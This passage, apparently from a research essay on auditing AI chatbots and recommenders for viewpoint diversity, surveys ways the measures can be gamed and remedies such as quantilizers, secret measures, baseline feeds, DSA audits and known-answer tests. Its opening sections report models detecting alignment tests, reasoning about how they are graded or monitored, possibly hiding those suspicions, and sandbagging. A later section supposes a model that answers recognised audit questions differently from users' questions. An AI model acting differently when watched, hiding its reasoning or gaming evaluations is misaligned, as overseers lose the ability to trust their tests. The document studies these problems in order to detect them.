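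There is good evidence that models can detect when someone is testing them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, followed the company's o3 model through reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Separately from the training, researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which its written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests. The model also did more of what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it. More recent training runs have shown the same trend.

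The model's reasoning changed with its incentives. In one test, OpenAI told the model that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above a certain level, and the model's comments about being evaluated became much more common during training. When OpenAI instead told it that a score below that level would block deployment, there was no such increase.

Later training didn't always remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, it reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether these larger drops mean the model now behaves well for good reasons or has stopped writing its suspicions down. The second possibility would resemble what happened in Google's run.

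A model that notices a test doesn't always behave differently. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Metagaming also seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Developers still take the possibility seriously, and the assessment of weapons risks in Google's October report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

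Diversity tests may be easy for a model to recognise. Wright and colleagues put the same 200 request templates to every model, and few real users ask about one topic, such as the Berlin Wall, in 200 different ways. Suppose a model recognises 80% of an auditor's questions and mentions a minority view in 90% of its answers to them, but in only 30% of its other answers. The auditor will find the minority view in 78% of answers, while users get it in 30%. This could happen without any intent to deceive. If the developer had trained the model on questions like the auditor's, it might have learned to give broad answers only to questions worded that way. Nobody has reported this behaviour on a diversity test, but few people have looked for it.

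### When the standard moves

An auditor who could observe every real answer would avoid that problem but would still need a baseline to compare the answers with, and a widely used system can change that baseline.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an official who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and make it wrong. A recommender's reference distribution can change in a similar way. *RADio* usually compares recommendations with the pool of available articles, and a newsroom may decide what to add to that pool based on what people read.

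In the earlier example, 20% of a newspaper's articles oppose a sugar tax. If its recommender shows opposing articles at only nine-tenths of their share of the pool, and the editors adjust the pool each year to match the previous year's readership, opposition falls to 18% in the first year, 16.2% in the second and 7% after ten years. Each year's recommendations look almost perfect, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the current pool of no more than 0.0005. But after ten years, the divergence from the original pool is 0.027, more than fifty times as high.

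This example is hypothetical, and real editors don't follow readership so mechanically. But the feedback could become stronger if AI systems also write the articles, because a company could then fill the pool with whatever articles its recommender can match most easily. Rewarding a system for both clicks and low divergence would favour a narrow pool, which is easier to represent accurately.

Opinions could change too. Many people would judge a news service by whether it gives readers what they want, and calibration, one of the measures Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose, formalises part of that standard. Suppose readers want 30% of the coverage of a war to come from its critics, and the system always gives them five percentage points less than they want. If their wishes move a fifth of the way towards what they see each month, they will want 29% after one month and 28% after two. After 25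 months they will want only 5%, and the system will show them none. The gap between what readers want and what they get will have stayed at five points, and a survey might find them quite satisfied throughout.

People's views almost certainly don't change this fast, and the news app tested during the Lower Saxony election had no detectable effect on party preferences. But a slow change over ten years would be much harder to detect than one during a single campaign. Even with a complete record of the change, researchers couldn't tell whether the system had hidden the critics' best arguments or readers had heard them and found them unconvincing.

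## Can the measures be made hard to game?

No remedy stops all of these exploits, but several reduce the gain from cheating or make it easier to notice. The simplest is to stop rewarding a system for ever higher scores.

### Minimum scores and quantilizers

A developer or regulator can set a minimum score and give no credit for exceeding it. A chatbot that already meets the minimum then gains nothing by adding reworded claims. Chen and colleagues' experiments lend some support to this approach. Putting a moderate weight on diversity slightly improved their model's answers, but a heavy weight nearly halved the answers' quality.

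A minimum limits how far a system pushes its score, but the system can still reach that minimum by gaming the measure. For example, a magazine required to publish three articles on bacteria can meet the requirement with three worthless paragraphs.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the methods too. Her "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent, instead of picking the best.

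Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's ordinary answers is padded with nonsense that gets an enormous diversity score. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and always uses the highest-scoring one, users will get a padded answer 63% of the time. Picking at random from the highest-scoring tenth reduces this to about 1%.

The general guarantee has a short proof. Let γ(a) be the probability of an action a in the ordinary distribution, and q the fraction the quantilizer picks from. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

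expected harm ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

On average, picking from the top 10% of actions causes at most ten times the harm of ordinary behaviour, and picking from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful, which is useful when the next exploit is hard to guess.

The same limit applies to benefits. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 mentions a minority view, at most 1% of the quantilizer's answers will mention it, so this method can't restore a view that the model has almost lost. MIRI also warns that the result depends strongly on the ordinary distribution and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repeated training could cause a related problem, because the limit grows tenfold each time a developer retrains the model on the selected answers and selects again. After three rounds of selection the limit is 1,000,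 so padding that began in one answer in 1,000 could be in all of them.

### Several measures, some of them secret

Several measures are harder to game at once if they have different loopholes. For example, an auditor who counts a chatbot's links by both website and owner would notice a propaganda network with 50 websites. *Platforms and Exposure Diversity* (Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj, 2023) compares 13 attempts to measure or promote diversity in what audiences see and use, and recommends that policymakers develop a set of indicators instead of one index.

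Adding measures helps less if they share a flaw. For example, a chatbot could raise its score on ten different ways of counting claims by rewording the same claim. The formula for independent experts applies here too, so ten measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones.

An auditor can also keep a measure out of training. Gao and colleagues could tell their models were getting worse only because they had a gold score that training didn't use. In the Gemini training runs that Google reported in October, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts when the training process had no access to its written reasoning.

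A secret measure becomes less secret over time, because a company learns something about it whenever it changes its system and sees its new score. An auditor could instead publish 20 measures and draw five at random each year. A company that could game 15 of the 20 would have only a 19% chance of being able to game all five drawn that year.

Secret measures are also hard to correct. A company fined under a secret formula couldn't check it for mistakes, as the Third Circuit checked the FCC's index. Publishing each measure after use would partly solve this. Changing measures also breaks comparisons over time, as the Media Pluralism Monitor's new questions did. The auditor can fix this by storing the chatbot's answers and rescoring them whenever the measure changes.

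### Testing what people see and know

A measure of how well the public understands dissenting views is much harder to game than a count of dissenting articles, because publishers can easily add articles that nobody reads. An auditor could ask a random sample of people each year to give the best argument against a policy they support. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If the share who could give such an argument fell from 30% to 28% in one year, the change would be too small to detect, but a fall to 10% over ten years would be obvious.

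A company could game this measure too if it knew the questions, by having its chatbot drill users in the answers. Schools and news events also affect what people know, so a fall in scores wouldn't show that AI was responsible. To show that, the auditor would need an experiment, such as giving some people ordinary search results and others AI answers for a few months. None of the four policy initiatives that Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj examined used experiments.

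Cost is another obstacle. Only two of the 13 initiatives could get their data cheaply, and media providers led both. Outsiders have to collect the data themselves or ask for it.

### Comparing a feed with a baseline

An auditor who gets the data needs something to compare it with. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes a "baseline feed", which is what a user would see if the platform did no filtering. On Twitter, for example, it could be the chronological timeline. The platform may reorder and remove posts, but the information in the filtered feed has to stay similar to that in the baseline.

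Suppose the accounts someone follows post 60 items for a sugar tax and 40 against it in a week. A filtered feed with 55% in favour would probably pass, while one with 95% in favour would fail. The regulator has to decide how far the feed may differ from what those accounts posted, but not how much opposition everyone ought to see.

The audit treats the algorithm as a black box, so the auditor sees what it does without reading its code or using private information about users. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) had proposed a black-box test for whether a platform meets a given regulation. It found that under some conditions the regulation costs the platform little, and that diverse content can help align the platform's interests with the regulator's. The later paper concludes that staying close to the baseline isn't very costly and doesn't create echo chambers.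 These results are theoretical, and a real platform's costs may differ.

A baseline feed reflects the user's own choices, so someone who follows only supporters of the tax will see no opposition in it. Campaigners can also fill a chronological feed by posting every ten minutes. In the large Facebook and Instagram experiments, chronological feeds had no significant effect on political knowledge, so a feed's closeness to a chronological one is better evidence about the platform's influence than about epistemic health.

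Chatbots have no unfiltered feed to use as a baseline, but their stored answers from an earlier year could serve instead. Comparing current answers with these would reveal a slow loss of diversity that a comparison with last month's answers would miss. However, the earlier answers may already have been narrow, and some changes since then will be improvements.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

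Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their own services at least once a year. These risks include any actual or foreseeable harm to "the freedom and pluralism of the media". The companies must then reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

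Peers also notes that these companies must offer at least one recommender that doesn't use profiling. An auditor could use its feed as a rough baseline, although it may rank posts by popularity rather than date.

The DSA sets no score for pluralism and, as the CMPF points out, doesn't define "systemic risk". Companies therefore have no number to game, but they choose how to rate their own risks. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google uses no scale. Facebook put the risk from child sexual abuse material at level 5, hate speech at 4 and copyright infringement at 2 before counting its safeguards, and all three at 2 after counting them. Outsiders can't tell from such ratings how well the safeguards work.

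National regulators are supposed to help with this. They sit on the European Board for Digital Services, which must publish an annual overview of the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. Watolla concludes that the first overview mostly summarises what companies and campaign groups had reported, without judging whether the safeguards work.

The rules reached chatbots only recently, when the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The deadline for complying is January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*), so it's too early to judge the results. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million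 users in the EU. It isn't clear how far they cover answers ChatGPT writes without searching, which can omit a minority view just as easily.

### Researchers' access to data

The DSA also lets outsiders check the companies' claims. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, entitles researchers to data that anyone can see on a platform. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and has applied in full only since October 2025. To get non-public data, researchers must also belong to a research institution, according to the European Commission (2025).

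X handled requests for public data badly. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X granted no applications in the first five months and accepted only 4.7% in May 2024. Three part-time employees assessed the requests. The Commission also decided that X can't forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public posts from its site.

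X then promised free and faster access. The Board for Digital Services judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions, but the Commission accepted it in July with some clarifications (EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has six months to carry it out, so nobody yet knows whether it will work.

Approval doesn't guarantee good data. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran artificial accounts that mostly viewed election content. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts through the platforms' official research tools.

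| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended posts that researchers could retrieve | about 75% | about 50% |
| Technical details available for those posts | 17% | 42% |

One cause of the gap on Instagram was that the research tool left out posts from accounts below a minimum number of followers. This matters for viewpoint diversity because unpopular opinions may often come from small accounts. Suppose 10% of the posts users see express dissent. If the tool left out half of all posts and 80% of the dissenting ones, a researcher would find dissent in only 4%. The study used only two accounts, and both companies have since changed what they count as public. But DW reports that in October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok weren't giving researchers adequate access.

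Non-public data could reveal more, such as how a platform tests changes to its recommender, but researchers have struggled to get any. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the data access system opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the request for failing five of seven conditions. The researchers hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in one of Ireland's official languages.

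They accept much of the blame and think such sensitive data should be hard to get. But regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May (European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026)). By 16 September they had approved none, according to a talk that Bruns summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Applicants must also say exactly what data they want without knowing what the company has, a problem that *The Great Data Standoff* describes as inherent in the system.

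### Known-answer tests

Even with perfect data, an auditor couldn't tell which of today's neglected views will turn out to be right, but we often know which views were right in past disputes. An auditor could give an AI system only the evidence available at some past date, ask it about a question that was open then, and check whether it brought up a minority hypothesis that scientists later accepted. The test would also include minority hypotheses that failed, because otherwise a system could pass by taking every fringe idea seriously.

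Continental drift is a good example. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents had once been joined. By 1930 there was substantial evidence, including the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America and matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. But nobody had identified a force strong enough to move a continent, and many geologists preferred to think that animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Most accepted drift only in the 1960s, after studies of the sea floor.

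The auditor would supply geological papers published up to 1930 and ask why the same fossils occur on continents separated by an ocean. A good answer would explain the land-bridge theory, then Wegener's theory of continental drift, with the best evidence for drift and the objection that no known force could move continents. It wouldn't have to endorse Wegener's theory.

The auditor could also ask for the probability that each of several minority hypotheses was true, and score each answer with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), and a lower total is better. The probabilities below are invented.

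| Hypothesis in 1930 | Outcome | Dismissive system | Credulous system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents drift | Accepted | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| The Earth has greatly expanded | Rejected | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| The Pacific basin is a scar left by the Moon | Rejected | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| Total Brier score | | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.38 |

The careful system does best even though it rates drift as probably false. Systems that reject or accept everything do badly, so the easiest ways of cheating don't work.

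None of the studies described so far included a test like this, so it is still a proposal. Bao and colleagues came closest when they compared models' hypotheses with scientists', but they didn't check which minority hypotheses later proved right.

The main difficulty is that every current chatbot was trained on texts saying that continents move. Telling it to ignore this wouldn't be reliable, and it might still recognize the case if the names were changed. A developer could train a new model only on texts from before 1931, but that would test the new model and not the chatbot people use. Disputes settled after a chatbot's training would make a fairer test, but there are few of them, and a correct minority view can take decades to be vindicated. If a system identified the correct minority view in seven of ten such disputes, its true success rate might be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

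An auditor could store chatbots' answers on a few hundred open disputes now and score them as the disputes are settled. No company could train its model on the correct answers, because nobody knows them yet. A company could still train its model to sound open-minded about everything, so the score should penalise confidence in hypotheses that fail.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of cases. Historians remember Wegener and forget most of the people who were wrong, so an auditor who picked famous examples would make minority views look more promising than they are. Drawing hypotheses at random from old journals would be better. Some correct ideas had little evidence at the time, and a system shouldn't lose many points for doubting them.

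### Periods without AI

Experts' unaided skill should be tested separately, because their results with AI can stay high while that skill disappears. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic software in randomly chosen weeks and compare detection rates over several years. Randomising the weeks would help separate the software's effect from that of changes in workload, which may explain part of the fall in detection rates in the Polish colonoscopy study.

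Such trials would have to be large. Researchers would need about 3,400 examinations before a fall in detection from 28% to 25%, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing the fall, whereas the Polish study compared 795 examinations with 648.

Periods without AI could also harm patients. If losing the software caused the drop in detection among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, 3,400 examinations without it would leave about 110 more patients with undetected polyps. Testing doctors on recorded cases avoids this risk and lets every doctor judge the same cases, but doctors may concentrate harder in a test than in their ordinary work. Suddenly losing the software may also disrupt doctors' habits without reducing their skill, so researchers should compare the first days of each period without AI with the last days.

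The same method could measure whether AI makes experts less independent. The organiser of an economic forecast could randomly assign half of a panel to write down their estimates before consulting any AI, and let the other half use it from the start. After enough forecasts, the organiser could calculate how strongly the experts' errors correlate within each half. If the correlation was 0.1 in the half that estimated first, 50 such experts would be as informative as 8.5 independent ones. If it was 0.3 in the other half, 50 would be as informative as 3.2. Some experts might use AI before they were allowed to, as some ICML reviewers did under a ban, so supervised sessions would give better evidence than promises.

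### Who does the measuring?

Many of the methods in earlier sections use language models to extract claims, sort papers or judge whether two statements mean the same thing. This is often the only practical way to analyze a set as large as 70 million claims. But the model doing the judging may miss the same things as the systems it evaluates. If a minority argument was rare in its training data, the model may classify it as a more common one, and a text that contains the argument will then look less diverse than it is.

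An auditor can plant known claims in the texts to check whether the judge misses rare claims more often than common ones. Suppose the judge finds 98% of common claims but only 70% of rare ones, and 5% of all claims are rare. The measured share of rare claims will be 3.6%. The auditor then switches to a better model that finds 90% of rare claims, while their true share drops to 4%. The measured share rises slightly, to 3.7%, even though the true share has fallen by a fifth. Running the new judge on the old texts would reveal the drop.

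Under the DSA, platforms pay for their own annual audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Funding audits from a levy on all platforms and having a regulator assign the auditors would weaken that incentive. But it would also give the regulator more power, and a government that wanted favourable results would have only one body to influence. Two audit teams with separate funding would be safer, particularly if they published their disagreements.

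Outside audits also need people who know the subject well enough to notice what an AI system has left out. If specialists rely on the same chatbots as everyone else, auditors may become unable to see the problem at about the time it becomes serious. Goanta and Iamnitchi report that one Irish regulator handles requests about most of the large platforms, which suggests that capable checkers are already scarce.

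As a precaution, specialists could code a large set of texts by hand now, noting which positions each contains and omits. Later auditors could test any language model against that record before trusting it as a judge. The record would gradually go out of date as new disputes arose, and somebody would still have to understand those disputes without help.
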